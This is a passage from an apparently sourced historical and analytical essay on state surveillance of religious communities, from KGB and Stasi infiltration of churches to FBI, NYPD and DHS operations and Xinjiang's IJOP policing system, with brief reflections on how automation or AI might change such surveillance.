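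Armes's *Chekists in Cassocks* describes a chain of command that ran from the Politburo through the party's propaganda department and the Council to the KGB, the Soviet security service. In 1987 the Russian Orthodox Church needed approval from the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the Council and the propaganda department before it could send priests to parishes in Brazil and Uruguay. RISU's *Moscow Patriarchate created by NKVD agents, according to SBU documents* reports that decades earlier, before the 1945 church council that elected a new patriarch, Moscow ordered its security police to make sure that their agents outnumbered other candidates for delegate.

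A state that controls clergy promotions can largely avoid the source limit. An ambitious Orthodox priest had his own reasons to cooperate, whereas a Stasi officer had to persuade a pastor to talk. Armes reports that students asked the bishop of Chelyabinsk in 1990 to help them start a youth group. The bishop asked for a list of the organisers and sent it to the local KGB. The KGB replied that such internal matters were no longer its business and passed the letters to the city council for publication.

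The number of clergy who worked for the KGB is much less certain. Gleb Yakunin, a dissident priest who saw KGB records as a member of a parliamentary commission, said that nine out of ten members of the top hierarchy were agents. Another priest, Georgi Edelshtein, said that half of all clergy were open or secret KGB employees. Both men knew the church well, but neither figure comes from a published count. Yakunin's figure at least covers a small group whose foreign trips left traces in the records.

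The commission's documents gave code names, and researchers identified the agents by matching KGB reports of foreign missions to church records of who had travelled. Free Russia Foundation's *At the Service of the Sovereign* calls this very easy. But it identifies the agent "Adamant" as Archbishop Clement of Kaluga, while Armes identifies him as Metropolitan Yuvenali. It also identifies "Svyatoslav" as Metropolitan Nikodim, who died in 1978, but Armes quotes a KGB report of an agent with that name working in 1980. The KGB may have reused the name, or someone may have made a mistake. Software could match such lists in seconds, but its matches would need the same care when a name fits more than one person.

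The KGB also reported that its agents had helped elect Emilio Castro in 1984 as head of the World Council of Churches, an international body based in Geneva, though he might have won without their help.

The state found it harder to control believers who avoided its system. A group of Baptists broke with their registered union in the early 1960s because they rejected state control. From 1971 their secret publishing house printed Bibles and hymnals. The KGB found one of its presses on a farm in Latvia in 1974, but the printing continued elsewhere. From 1972 to 1989, priests and nuns in Lithuania's legal Catholic Church secretly produced the *Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania*, a typed record of arrests, searches and harassment. The KGB arrested typists and distributors, and in 1983 the editor, Sigitas Tamkevičius, but others took over.

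The KGB had agents even in the True Orthodox Church, an underground church. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who secretly copied files, recorded their code names, according to the Wilson Center. Yakunin therefore overstated how safe these churches were when he said in Christianity Today's *The KGB Files* that "only the deepest underground unregistered churches were not infiltrated." The underground groups survived some infiltration because they could replace the people they lost.

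### The campaign against Bible smuggling

In February 1975, the heads of the Warsaw Pact's security services met and agreed on joint action against the Vatican, the World Council of Churches and other Western religious bodies, according to the Wilson Center. Western evangelicals were meanwhile smuggling Bibles across the border in vans with false walls. One van could hide 1,400 Bibles, according to Heimann's *Christian Outlaws* (2025). By 1973, the Stasi had identified seven smuggling channels in East Germany and set up at least three operations against them.

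The smugglers kept secrets much as an intelligence service does. Operation Mobilisation, one of the largest groups, told each courier as little as possible and made couriers memorise addresses, so an arrested courier could reveal only a small part of the network. The journalist Elisabeth Braw writes in Religion News Service's *When pastors were spies* (2019) that the KGB badly wanted to learn how the networks worked but had failed to. The Stasi found out through a pastor who worked for it and offered to be a courier for the smugglers.

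Once the Stasi and the KGB had an agent on a Bible-smuggling route, they did not need to shut it down. As their agents infiltrated further, more and more Bibles ended up in the two services' storerooms, according to a review of Braw's book in Christianity Today. The Western groups sending the Bibles did not know this and reported the lost shipments to their donors as successes.

Heimann recounts how Czechoslovak border guards detected smuggled Christian literature without an informant. In early 1987, guards at the Strážný crossing noticed a pattern among Ford camper vans. Each carried two or three people of different nationalities, who said they had borrowed the van from friends. Their visas came from Vienna, and they usually left within 48 hours, before they would have had to register with the police. On 2 February the guards stopped a van that fitted the pattern. They used a tape measure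 to establish that its drawers ended 15 to 20 centimetres short of the outer wall, and found Christian literature in the gap.

This success came from analysis. Much of the pattern was in visas and vehicle papers that guards had been checking for years, and a computer comparing those records might have found it much sooner. The smugglers would presumably have adapted. Operation Mobilisation questioned every courier who returned from an arrest about what the guards knew and what tools they had used, so it could change its methods.

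### Why large churches fared better than small ones

A shortage of officers protected believers only where their neighbours would not inform on them. The Gestapo could use denunciations against Jehovah's Witnesses because many Germans disliked the group or feared the police. Polish officers could not rely on denunciations, so they built up files on the whole clergy and recruited priests. A state can now use phones and cameras to collect some of the information that hostile neighbours once supplied. That would matter most to groups like the Polish Catholics, whose neighbours had protected them by keeping quiet.

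Cohesion reduced the number of informants, as the Polish religious orders and the smugglers' networks show, but it did not reliably protect people from arrest. The Jehovah's Witnesses were close-knit and secretive, and the Gestapo still broke their organisation. Bishop Galen and most Polish bishops worked openly and kept their posts. Having many followers seems to have protected religious groups better than secrecy did, because a government that arrested a popular bishop risked a revolt. The unregistered Baptists are a partial exception because they kept going despite being few, but by then the Soviet state was mostly jailing believers rather than killing them.

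### What the missing files hide

Fire and bombing destroyed nearly all of the Gestapo's files on suspects. According to Gellately's book review *The Gestapo* (2015), about 70,000 survived in Düsseldorf, 19,000 in Würzburg and 12,000 in Speyer. The denunciation studies therefore rest on a few parts of western and southern Germany, and nobody can repeat them for Berlin. The Stasi later used surviving Gestapo records in a failed campaign to discredit Erich Frost, who had led the underground Witnesses and later ran their West German branch, according to *Operativer Vorgang „Writer“* (1999).

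Handke writes that no complete file on a priest survives from the security offices of Poland's Poznań region and its neighbours, because officers systematically destroyed them, mostly in 1989 and early 1990. The remaining records in Poznań are mostly statistics, which show how many informants the officers claimed to have but not what those informants told them. Some files may be privately held. According to America's *Tarnished Good Guys* (2007), the archbishop of Lublin said that a former secret police employee had offered to sell him the church's files.

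Russia's parliamentary commission lost access to the KGB archives in January 1992, after the head of foreign intelligence and Patriarch Aleksi II both appealed to the chairman of parliament. Armes reports that the patriarch appears in those archives under the code name "Drozdov". The documents that came out before the commission lost access focus heavily on foreign missions and senior bishops, so they are a poor guide to ordinary parish priests.

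Researchers have had to rely on archives outside Russia. Swiss files indicate that the present patriarch, Kirill, worked for the KGB in Geneva in the 1970s, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s church leader Patriarch Kirill spied for KGB in Geneva in 1970s* (2023), though most of the 37 entries on him concern only visas and travel. Ukraine has opened its own KGB archives, as East-West Church Report's *Opening Up the KGB Archives in Ukraine* (2020) describes, so historians can study the surveillance of believers there in far more detail than in Russia.

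## Official inquiries and court records in the United States and Britain

Historians could read the Stasi's files because the state that kept them had collapsed, but American and British agencies have never lost control of their files in that way. Most of what the public knows about their surveillance of religious groups comes from legislatures, courts and outside reviewers that made officials answer questions, often under oath. Sworn admissions deserve a good deal of trust because lying under oath is a crime, especially when the admissions embarrass the witness, but they cover only what the questioners thought to ask about.

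### The FBI, the Nation of Islam and Martin Luther King

In January 1975 the US Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee questioned FBI officials, obtained their internal papers and published its final report in April 1976. Much of the report concerns COINTELPRO, a group of secret FBI programmes that ran from 1956 to 1971. Besides collecting information, agents in these programmes sent anonymous letters, planted newspaper stories and spread rumours to break up the groups they were watching.

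In August 1967 the FBI extended COINTELPRO to what it called "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups". Its targets included the Nation of Islam, a Black American Muslim movement, and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which Martin Luther King and other ministers had founded to campaign nonviolently for civil rights. The programme's supervisor told the committee that it covered many organisations that were not really black nationalist but were "in fact primarily black".

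The Nation of Islam was a harder case than King's organisation, because it preached racial separation and some of its members attacked defectors. The FBI tapped the phone of its leader, Elijah Muhammad, from 1957 to 1966 and ran informants among his followers. In January 1969 the bureau's Chicago office reported that factional disputes had developed inside the Nation, citing Malcolm X as the most notable example. He had left in 1964, and gunmen killed him the following year. The Chicago agents had an interest in claiming credit for the split, and Malcolm X had his own reasons to quarrel with Muhammad.

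The FBI began investigating King's organisation in October 1962 because it believed that two of his advisers had ties to the Communist Party. A year later Attorney General Robert Kennedy let it tap the phones at King's home and offices. From January 1964 agents also hid microphones in at least fifteen of his hotel rooms. That November the FBI sent King a tape made from these recordings, with an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. It also tried and failed to stop Pope Paul VI from meeting him. From 1965 James Harrison, an accountant at the organisation's headquarters, was a paid FBI informant. The historian David Garrow identified him in *The FBI and Martin Luther King, Jr.* (1981).

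The FBI never had evidence that King was a communist. On 23 August 1963, five days before the March on Washington, its domestic intelligence division reported that the Communist Party had tried to influence the civil rights movement and had largely failed. J. Edgar Hoover, the director, rejected the report. A week later William Sullivan, who ran the division, wrote that Hoover was right and his own staff had been wrong. Sullivan later told the committee that he and his staff "had to engage in a lot of nonsense" they did not believe, or they would have been finished.

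Unlike the Stasi officers in Magdeburg, the FBI's analysts reached the right conclusion, but they withdrew it. Although a language model could have written the August report in minutes, Hoover could have rejected it just as easily.

The FBI also had many sources, including 7,402 "ghetto informants" in 1972, people such as shopkeepers whom agents asked to listen for trouble in Black neighbourhoods. The committee counted more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives since 1960, but prosecutors had not charged anyone since 1957 under the laws against planning or advocating the overthrow of the government. FBI officials said they were trying to prevent violence rather than win convictions, and there was a lot of violence in the 1960s. That defence is hard to test because nobody can know how many riots the FBI prevented. It is weakest for the FBI's investigation of a group of ministers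 whose leader preached nonviolence.

### Recording in the Sanctuary churches

In the early 1980s, churches across the United States began to shelter people fleeing the wars in El Salvador and Guatemala, most of whom the government refused asylum. Members of this Sanctuary movement publicly announced what they were doing, so the immigration service had evidence of their conduct before it sent anyone into a church. The FBI never had such evidence about King.

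In 1984 the service sent undercover agents and paid informants into the movement in Arizona. The main informant, Jesús Cruz, had previously smuggled migrants. He offered to help as a driver, joined a Bible study group and went to meetings with a hidden recorder. The operation produced about a hundred tapes. In January 1985 prosecutors announced charges against sixteen people, including clergy and nuns. Eleven stood trial in Tucson, where the jury heard only a small part of the tapes. In May 1986 the jurors convicted eight and acquitted three, and the judge sent nobody to prison.

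This was a success by the ordinary standards of policing, but it also harmed congregations that had broken no law. Four Arizona churches sued, saying that members had withdrawn from church life, a Bible study group had closed for lack of participants, and people had become less open in prayer and less willing to seek a pastor's counsel. A federal appeals court held in 1989 that churches could sue over such harm, without deciding whether their account was true. Software could now transcribe a hundred tapes in an afternoon, but the government would still need someone like Cruz, whom the congregation trusted to drive refugees.

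### New York's Demographics Unit

After the attacks of September 2001, the New York Police Department (NYPD) hired David Cohen, a CIA veteran, as its intelligence chief. The Handschu settlement allowed his officers to investigate only when they had specific information about a crime. Bridge Initiative's *Factsheet*, a summary from Georgetown University, reports that Cohen told the court that American mosques were largely radicalised and that the settlement's rules prevented police from following Muslims who might be planning attacks. The court loosened the rules in 2003.

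The department then set up a secret Demographics Unit to map Muslim life in and around the city. Internal papers that the Associated Press published in 2011 describe a team of sixteen officers who spoke at least five languages. The unit covered 28 "ancestries of interest". The list included almost every Muslim-majority country and "American Black Muslims", a religious category rather than an ancestry. Plainclothes officers known as "rakers" visited cafés, bookshops and other places where their backgrounds helped them fit in, and wrote daily reports on what they overheard.

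The department also had informants, whom officers called "mosque crawlers", who reported on sermons, supplied the names of worshippers and took photographs inside mosques. According to the Bridge Initiative, police initially studied more than 250 mosques in New York and New Jersey, listed 263 "hot spots" and identified 31 Muslim student associations, seven of them "of concern". Like the Stasi, officers recruited informants who needed something from them. They questioned people facing arrest about their communities, and offered Muslim prisoners better conditions or help after release.

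On 28 June 2012 Assistant Chief Thomas Galati, who commanded the Intelligence Division, testified in the Handschu case that information from the Demographics Unit "has not commenced an investigation". NYCLU's *NYPD Testimony on Muslim Surveillance Operation Highlights Futility of Spying* quotes him as saying, "I never made a lead from rhetoric that came from a Demographics report". He had been at the division since 2006 and did not recall any earlier leads, but acknowledged that there might have been some.

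Galati still defended the unit as an important tool. According to *NYPD*, an Associated Press report on the testimony, the police had hoped the unit would give early warning of terrorism. They also thought that if they got a tip about, say, an Afghan terrorist in the city, they would know where he was likely to rent a room and buy food. This second purpose is reasonable, and a map could serve it without ever producing a lead.

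Galati's examples were much weaker. Rakers had recorded two Pakistani men complaining about airport security. Galati said this was useful because the men spoke Urdu, which suggested to him that a terrorist might feel comfortable in the same place. The Associated Press pointed out that about 15 million Pakistanis and 60 million Indians speak Urdu. Galati also said that customers in a Lebanese café who came from southern Lebanon might sympathise with Hezbollah, the armed movement that dominates the area.

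The department had one case to counter Galati's testimony. In 2004 police arrested Shahawar Matin Siraj, a bookshop clerk in Brooklyn, and James Elshafay for plotting to bomb the Herald Square subway station. Mitchell Silber, formerly the department's senior analyst, said the tip came from the Demographics Unit. *NYPD's Spying Program*, from the blog emptywheel, reproduces the transcript, in which Galati said there had been some indication that officers visited a place that later came under investigation, but that he could not definitively link the case to the unit.

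Even if Silber was right, the case would only weakly support mapping, because the police built it with an informant, Osama Eldawoody. They paid him about $100,000, and he encouraged the two men. Elshafay pleaded guilty and testified against Siraj. In 2006 a jury rejected Siraj's claim of entrapment and convicted him, and a judge sentenced him to 30 years. A raker's visit might have brought the shop to the police's attention, but it could not have shown that Siraj was willing to take part in a bombing.

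The police had a chance to use their map in September 2009, when they learned that Najibullah Zazi, who had gone to school in Queens, was coming to New York to bomb the subway. Matt Apuzzo and Adam Goldman, two of the reporters who exposed the unit, describe the case in *Enemies Within* (2013). Years of police reports on Muslim neighbourhoods in Queens had not led to Zazi, and the warning came from an intercepted email to an al-Qaeda contact. Detectives then showed his photograph to an imam who had helped them before. The imam contacted Zazi's family and then Zazi, who learned that the police were asking about him.

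Galati's admission is strong evidence because it went against his own interest, but it covers less than people often claim. He was talking about the Demographics Unit's reports, whereas Bridge Initiative applies his admission to the whole surveillance programme. The Siraj case shows that the department's informants could produce a conviction, though some of their methods were dubious. Shamiur Rahman, a young informant with a record of minor drug arrests, told the Associated Press in 2012 that police had taught him to "create and capture", which meant starting a conversation about jihad and reporting the replies. He said he had earned as much as $1,000 a month.

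The unit had enough officers to collect a great deal of information, so a shortage of analysts does not seem to explain its failure. AI could have transcribed and translated every conversation in all 263 hot spots, but this would have given the police far more everyday talk, such as complaints about airport security.

### The four-stage model of radicalisation

In 2007 the NYPD published *Radicalization in the West*, in which Silber and his colleague Arvin Bhatt set out a theory of what its officers should look for. The report divided the path to terrorism into four stages. In "pre-radicalization" a man lives an ordinary life. In "self-identification", often after a crisis such as losing a job, he begins to explore a strict form of Islam and finds friends who share it. In "indoctrination" he comes to believe that his faith requires violence. In "jihadization" he accepts a personal duty to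 fight and begins to plan an attack.

The report's signs of the second stage included giving up cigarettes, drinking and gambling, growing a beard, wearing traditional Islamic clothing and becoming active in community affairs. Many harmless people do these things when they become more religious. One sign of the third stage was withdrawing from the mosque, so a man could attract suspicion by starting to attend and again by stopping. The report also listed places where it thought radicalisation happened, including mosques, student associations, cafés, bookshops and butchers, and rakers were visiting the same kinds of places.

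Silber and Bhatt worked backwards from about a dozen known plots and groups, including the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005. Like the Spanish figures on mosques, that method can show what plotters had in common, but not whether a man with a beard is more likely to become a plotter. The report acknowledged part of the problem, saying that many people who start on this path stop before the end and that there was "no useful profile" for predicting who would continue.

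MI5, Britain's domestic security service, came to a different view of religion after studying several hundred people involved in violent extremism. According to a 2008 *Guardian* report on the study, many did not practise their faith regularly, and MI5 found some evidence that a well-established religious identity protects against radicalisation. The study is restricted, so outsiders cannot check its methods either, but it covered many more cases than the New York report.

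The police later agreed, in a settlement, to take the report off their website and stop relying on it to open investigations. But its checklist is the part of the New York programme that would be easiest to automate. Software can detect new beards in photographs and changes in mosque attendance in phone records, and using it this way would repeat the checklist's errors across a whole city.

### Craig Monteilh and the source limit

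From July 2006 to October 2007, the FBI paid Craig Monteilh, a California fitness trainer with fraud convictions, to spy on Muslims in Orange County. He took the name Farouk al-Aziz, posed as a man of French and Syrian descent who wanted to recover his roots, and formally converted at the Islamic Center of Irvine. He prayed there, lifted weights with young men and collected phone numbers and email addresses. He carried recorders disguised as key fobs, and he said he sometimes left one behind to record after he had gone. He said the FBI paid him about $177,000.

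By 2007 Monteilh, an FBI informant, was talking to worshippers about violent jihad, and he told two of them that he had access to weapons. They were frightened and reported him, as counter-terrorism police ask the public to do. Hussam Ayloush, the local head of a Muslim civil rights group, passed their report to the FBI, and the mosque obtained a restraining order against Monteilh.

East German church workers had protected themselves in much the same way, by telling a bishop about any approach from the Stasi. But an East German pastor usually knew that the man talking to him was an official. The worshippers in Irvine caught Monteilh only because he overplayed his part, and a quieter informant might have gone undetected for years.

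Ahmadullah Niazi was one of the men who reported Monteilh. In 2009 federal prosecutors charged Niazi with lying on immigration papers, and at his bail hearing an FBI agent testified about an informant's recordings. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2010. By then Monteilh had begun telling reporters about his work, and in 2011 he supported three Muslims who sued the FBI. His time in the mosques, about fourteen months, led to no terrorism convictions.

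The FBI has confirmed that Monteilh was an informant. It also said that the investigation, Operation Flex, focused on fewer than 25 people and aimed to prevent possible attacks. Monteilh said that his handlers told him to gather as much information as he could on Muslims in general. His fraud conviction undermines his credibility equally as a witness against the FBI and as a source for it. The government has refused to say why it was interested in the people it investigated, claiming that the reason is a state secret, so no court has tested either account.

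The equipment mattered little in this case. Monteilh's recorders worked, and a language model could have transcribed everything they picked up. But if an informant starts a conversation about bombs, an accurate transcript mainly records his own suggestions. An analyst who knew he had started it could discount them, but software that counted violent words might rank the people around him as dangerous.

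### Birmingham's cameras

Project Champion used cameras instead of informants. In 2010 contractors working for the police put up 218 of them around Sparkbrook and Washwood Heath, two districts of Birmingham with large Muslim populations. Most of the cameras read number plates, and 72 were hidden. They formed a ring, so hardly anyone could have driven in or out without being recorded. A national counter-terrorism fund paid the cost of about £3 million, but residents were told that the cameras were there to deal with ordinary crime.

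The police had reason to worry about the city, where in 2007 they had broken up a plot to kidnap and behead a Muslim soldier in the British army. But the surveillance used address as a rough stand-in for religion, and the cameras would have recorded everybody who drove past, including a great many people going to work, to school or to Friday prayers.

The *Guardian* revealed the purpose in June 2010. Residents protested, and the police put bags over the visible cameras before the system went into use. In a review published that September, Sara Thornton, the chief constable of another force, found that the police had misled residents and councillors about the project's purpose and had given little thought to whether it complied with the law. She considered the damage to trust serious. The chief constable of West Midlands Police apologised, and contractors removed the cameras in 2011.

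The cameras never operated, so nobody knows whether they would have helped to catch anyone. The project still shows that staffing had become a weaker limit on surveillance well before the current generation of AI. Following every car in two districts would have taken thousands of officers, but a £3 million camera system could do much of that work. Public anger stopped the project after a newspaper reported what the cameras were for.

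### Undercover agents in Minnesota's churches

In the winter of 2025–26 the US Department of Homeland Security sent large numbers of immigration agents to Minnesota. Federal agents killed two people during the operation, and tens of thousands protested. Several churches let protest groups use their rooms. In June 2026 prosecutors charged 15 activists with conspiring to impede or injure federal officers. All 15 pleaded not guilty, and the indictment contains no evidence that they hurt anyone, according to MPR News' *Twin Cities churches go to court seeking full details of federal surveillance* (2026).

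The prosecutors had to give the defence many of the reports behind the charges. Kevin Riach, who represents the lead defendant, Isaac Sant, filed some of them in court on 13 August. He quotes them in *Defendant's Motion for Discovery Under Rule 16 and Brady/Giglio* (2026), in which he asks for the rest. The motion is an advocate's document, written in heated language, but the government has confirmed several of the main facts.

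The first batch of documents described undercover agents at events in five churches. *In Worship and in Court, Churches Respond to DHS Spying* (Kaylor, 2026) gives the dates.

| Date | Church |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2025 | First Universalist Church, Minneapolis |
| 1 February 2026 | Prince of Peace Lutheran Church, Roseville |
| 8 April 2026 | Zion Lutheran Church, Ann Arbor, Michigan |
| 14 April 2026 | St. John the Evangelist Episcopal Church, St. Paul |
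| 28 May 2026 | University Baptist Church, Minneapolis |

Later papers added a second visit to St. John's and one to Hennepin Avenue United Methodist Church. The first visit came more than six weeks before the department's investigative branch formally opened "Operation Puppet Master", the first of its two investigations, on 28 January.

At Prince of Peace, American agents noted the licence plates of people who came to a meeting of protesters. They used the plates to get names, searched social media for photographs, and compiled what they called an "intel workup" on each person, with address, family and job. The agents could identify people from the car park, where a Stasi handler would have needed an informant to name them. Many of the people identified had not been accused of a crime.

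At University Baptist, the government was interested in a martial arts group that met in the gym. An undercover agent attended a class on 28 May and secretly recorded it. Kaylor (2026) reports in *DHS Denies Violating Injunction, But Refuses to Give Evidence* that she dropped the recording device and had to go back into the building for it. On three other occasions, agents watched from outside as people entered and left. Two of the four operations were on Sundays.

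Good Faith Media's *The U.S. Has a History of Spying on Churches* (2026) notes that in all these cases the agents appear to have been following outside groups that used church buildings. The surveillance was aimed at politics more than belief, but it still affected congregations, as it had in East Germany, where peace groups also met in church rooms.

The government has defended the operation in two courts. It said it targeted the people it later charged, not the thousands of peaceful protesters, and called its methods "standard law enforcement practice", according to NPR's *Churches, libraries and breweries* (2026). Agents believed that one of the 15, Cam Kennedy, was arranging a meeting at University Baptist to plan violence against federal officers. A court order barred the department from immigration enforcement at that church. On 4 September, a government lawyer argued that the order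 did not apply because the aim was "to protect federal officers" and Kennedy was not an immigrant, according to MPR News' *Feds say they were not conducting 'immigration enforcement'* (2026).

If agents had information that Kennedy was planning violence, sending someone to the class is easy to defend. Even the manager of a brewery where an agent attended a protest meeting told NPR that he could see why the government would want to check. The workups at Prince of Peace are much harder to justify. Desmond Garcia, a Homeland Security agent, swore to the grand jury that nobody was investigated, or even researched, for activities that the First Amendment protects, and that there was a criminal reason for looking at every individual. But agents had researched everyone they could identify at a church meeting, so his testimony was wrong unless they had evidence against each of those people.

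The papers also raise doubts about the quality of the information. Steve Sylvester, the pastor of Prince of Peace, has questioned whether the agent's account of the meeting there was accurate. At a public library, a group told an undercover agent that it focused on peaceful protest. The agent then told one member privately that he worked in construction and could build things for more "direct-action" protests, and that he did not mind going to jail. Rahman and Monteilh had also brought up the subject they were supposed to be listening for.

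The agents also ran Sant's face through Clearview AI, a search engine for faces that draws on photographs from the internet. According to the defence motion, the results marked as "accepted" included pictures of another man with his pregnant wife and young daughter, taken from that man's Facebook page. Those pictures are now in the department's databases under Sant's name. The word "accepted" suggests that an employee reviewed the match and approved it without catching the mistake.

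Prosecutor Sommer Honeycutt told the court on 27 August that the defence already had more than enough material, including terabytes of chats from the messaging app Signal and dozens of undercover reports, according to States Newsroom's *Attorney argues to force government to release more surveillance records* (2026). Riach wants much more. The government has admitted withholding five numbered reports from its second investigation, "Project Whipple Shield", saying they belong to a separate inquiry. It has also not handed over the contents of the agents' undercover phones and laptops.

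The department admitted in court that it does not know how many churches it has watched, according to Kaylor (2026) in *Minnesota Churches Seek Records on DHS Spying*. On 18 November, three of the churches asked the judge to order full disclosure. They said that the reports recorded no unlawful conduct on their premises, that the churches had spent more on security, and that some members had stopped attending in person. The courts were still considering the dispute as of 29 November, according to Ecumenical News' *Churches in US state seek records on homeland security*.

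### How operations come to light

The Minnesota churches learned about the agents only because prosecutors charged 15 people. If the investigation had ended without charges, the reports would probably have stayed in the department's files. This seriously biases court records, because most people who attend a watched church or mosque will never be charged, and so will never have a lawyer with the right to demand the file.

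Other operations first became public through unofficial disclosures. In March 1971, activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to newspapers. The public first saw the word COINTELPRO in those files. The Associated Press got the New York documents from leaks. Official inquiries mostly came later and added sworn testimony and detail.

Secrecy could be hiding successes as well as abuses. A long record of secret successes seems unlikely, because American and British police who stop a bombing normally charge someone and announce it. It is more plausible that police sometimes frightened a plotter into giving up, which would leave no trial and no public record.

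Agencies have several ways to refuse when people ask about surveillance. In the Monteilh case, courts have accepted the state secrets claim as a possible ground for withholding evidence. In 2018 New York's highest court let the NYPD "neither confirm nor deny" that it had files on a Harlem imam and a Muslim student. In August 2026 a Homeland Security agent used nearly the same words about churches.

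Withheld evidence would sometimes have changed the outcome of a trial. In 1966 a jury convicted three men of murdering Malcolm X. In 2021 a New York judge cleared two of them, Muhammad Aziz and Khalil Islam, after prosecutors found that the FBI and the NYPD had withheld evidence in their favour. The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover had told witnesses not to reveal that they were its informants. Aziz and Islam had each spent about twenty years in prison, and Islam had died in 2009.

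The FBI's recordings of King have remained closed for even longer. In 1977 a federal judge ordered the National Archives to seal the tapes and transcripts for fifty years, until early 2027.

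## Police databases and scoring systems in Xinjiang and Turkey

New York's police had sent officers to listen in cafés, but in 2016 and 2017 Chinese and Turkish officials used computers to search records of phones, cars, bank accounts and families for signs of a forbidden religious allegiance. They detained people by the tens of thousands. The software mostly compared lists, applied simple rules and added up points, as large language models were not yet in use.

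### The police app in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In spring 2017 its government began sending very large numbers of them to political indoctrination camps, which it called vocational training centres. The camps had watchtowers and armed police, and by credible estimates they held up to a million people. To decide whom to send, officials relied partly on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that gathers records on residents and flags people for investigation. A state-owned military contractor, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), built the system.

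The central system remains closed to outsiders, but officials used it through a phone app. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, obtained a copy of the app in early 2018, and Cure53, a security firm, reverse-engineered it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the results. The investigators had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they saw the app's forms, menus and code but no personal data.

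Officials used the app to enter personal details, report anything suspicious and carry out "investigative missions" sent by the central system. The details included a person's height, blood type, car colour, religion, politics and activities abroad. One menu listed 36 types of person for special attention, and other parts of the app added more.

| What officials looked at | Examples of what counted as suspicious |
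|---|---|
| Religion | Acting as an imam without state approval; going on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission; collecting money for mosques "with enthusiasm" |
| Home life | Seldom using the front door; using an "abnormal" amount of electricity; having more children than the rules allowed |
| Phones | Giving up a smartphone; using any of 51 listed tools, including WhatsApp |
| Movement | Leaving the district of registration; returning home suddenly after a long absence; registering to travel abroad |
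| Relationships | Having a relative who had obtained a new phone number or had links abroad |

A few items were obviously connected with violence, such as knowing how to make explosives or having a suicide bomber in the family. Most had no obvious connection with it, and most did not mention religion. As under the New York police checklist, opposite acts could both attract suspicion, such as using WhatsApp and giving up a smartphone.

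### From a flag to a camp

The platform drew on data from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe an identity card. Some checkpoints also recorded the identifying numbers of people's phones without notifying them. One of these stood at the entrance to the Aq Mosque in Urumqi, the regional capital. Much of the analysis seems to have been simple. For instance, if the person buying petrol did not own the car, the system sent an official to find out why.

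The official then questioned the person and chose an explanation from a menu. For high electricity use, the choices included new appliances, building work and farming. If none applied, the official could mark the person as suspicious and ask for a police investigation. Local officials and police decided whom to detain, and prosecutors and courts do not seem to have taken part.

Human Rights Watch (2020) traced one case from a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees in Aksu prefecture. The platform had flagged "Ms T" for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls in March 2017 from a foreign number, which her sister answered when researchers called it.

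The Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's confidential *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) shows how often flags led to detention. It reports that the platform gave officials in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" between 19 and 25 June 2017. The bulletin is one of the China Cables, documents that an anonymous source in Xinjiang leaked through Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur in exile, and that journalists published in November 2019.

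| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that officials judged almost everyone the system flagged to be worth detaining. That holds if the second group consists of people officials wanted to detain but couldn't, as the wording suggests, which brings the total to about 90% of those flagged.

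Local officials still had some influence on the outcome. Hotan prefecture detained 542 of its 3,282 flagged people as criminal suspects, while the bulletin lists no such detentions in Kashgar, which had five times as many flags. Zenz (2020) found in *The Karakax List* that internments peaked that spring and early summer, so multiplying the week's figures by 52 would give a misleading total for the year.

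The same bulletin reports that the checks had turned up bad data. Some of the people flagged had moved away, others did not match their phones or identity cards, and some were dead, with someone else using their papers. The regional leadership called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to try harder to check them.

### How much labour the system needed

In Konasheher, the one county with nearly complete records, the software picked out fewer than half of the people detained. The records come from the Xinjiang Police Files, which an anonymous hacker took from police computers and gave to Adrian Zenz, a German researcher. In *The Xinjiang Police Files*, Zenz (2022) counted about 23,447 adults from non-Han ethnic groups (the Han are China's majority) in the county's camps, detention centres or prisons in 2017 and 2018, over 12% of its non-Han adults. The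 software had recommended just over 10,000 of them for detention or a closer look.

People, rather than software, found many of the others. From 2014 the regional government sent 200,000 officials to live in or visit villages and report on the residents. That is roughly one official for every 120 inhabitants of Xinjiang, not counting the police. The Stasi had fewer full-time staff per inhabitant, though the officials in Xinjiang also had other duties.

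Instructions from Hotan in early 2017 made each official responsible for 40 households. Teams visited homes by day and met in the evening to decide who looked suspicious. According to Zenz's study of the Karakax List, one set of rules called for four or five visitors to an ordinary household, and seven or eight, with a police escort, to a distrusted one.

The platform added to this work because every flag required someone to visit a home, ask questions and fill in a form. An official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that he and his colleagues could not have finished their checks if they had taken them all seriously. When the system lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in his fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that and left. The official also said that each area had earlier had arrest quotas, which officers filled with drunkards, people who argued with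 their neighbours and people they considered lazy.

Automation therefore eased one shortage of staff and created another, and the database filled up with answers that nobody had checked.

The technology did help the government control its own staff. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. In 2018 Wang Ruilei, a camp guard, switched off the cameras so that they would not record the delivery of a meal he had ordered. This set off an alarm at the prefecture's command centre, and he spent three days in confinement.

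Resistance was riskier for senior officials. Wang Yongzhi, the Communist Party secretary of Yarkand county, released thousands of detainees, and the party later removed and prosecuted him. Because the detention campaign depended on officials to carry it out, his refusal briefly limited it in one county. A government that can see what each official does will notice such a refusal sooner.

### The reasons officials wrote down

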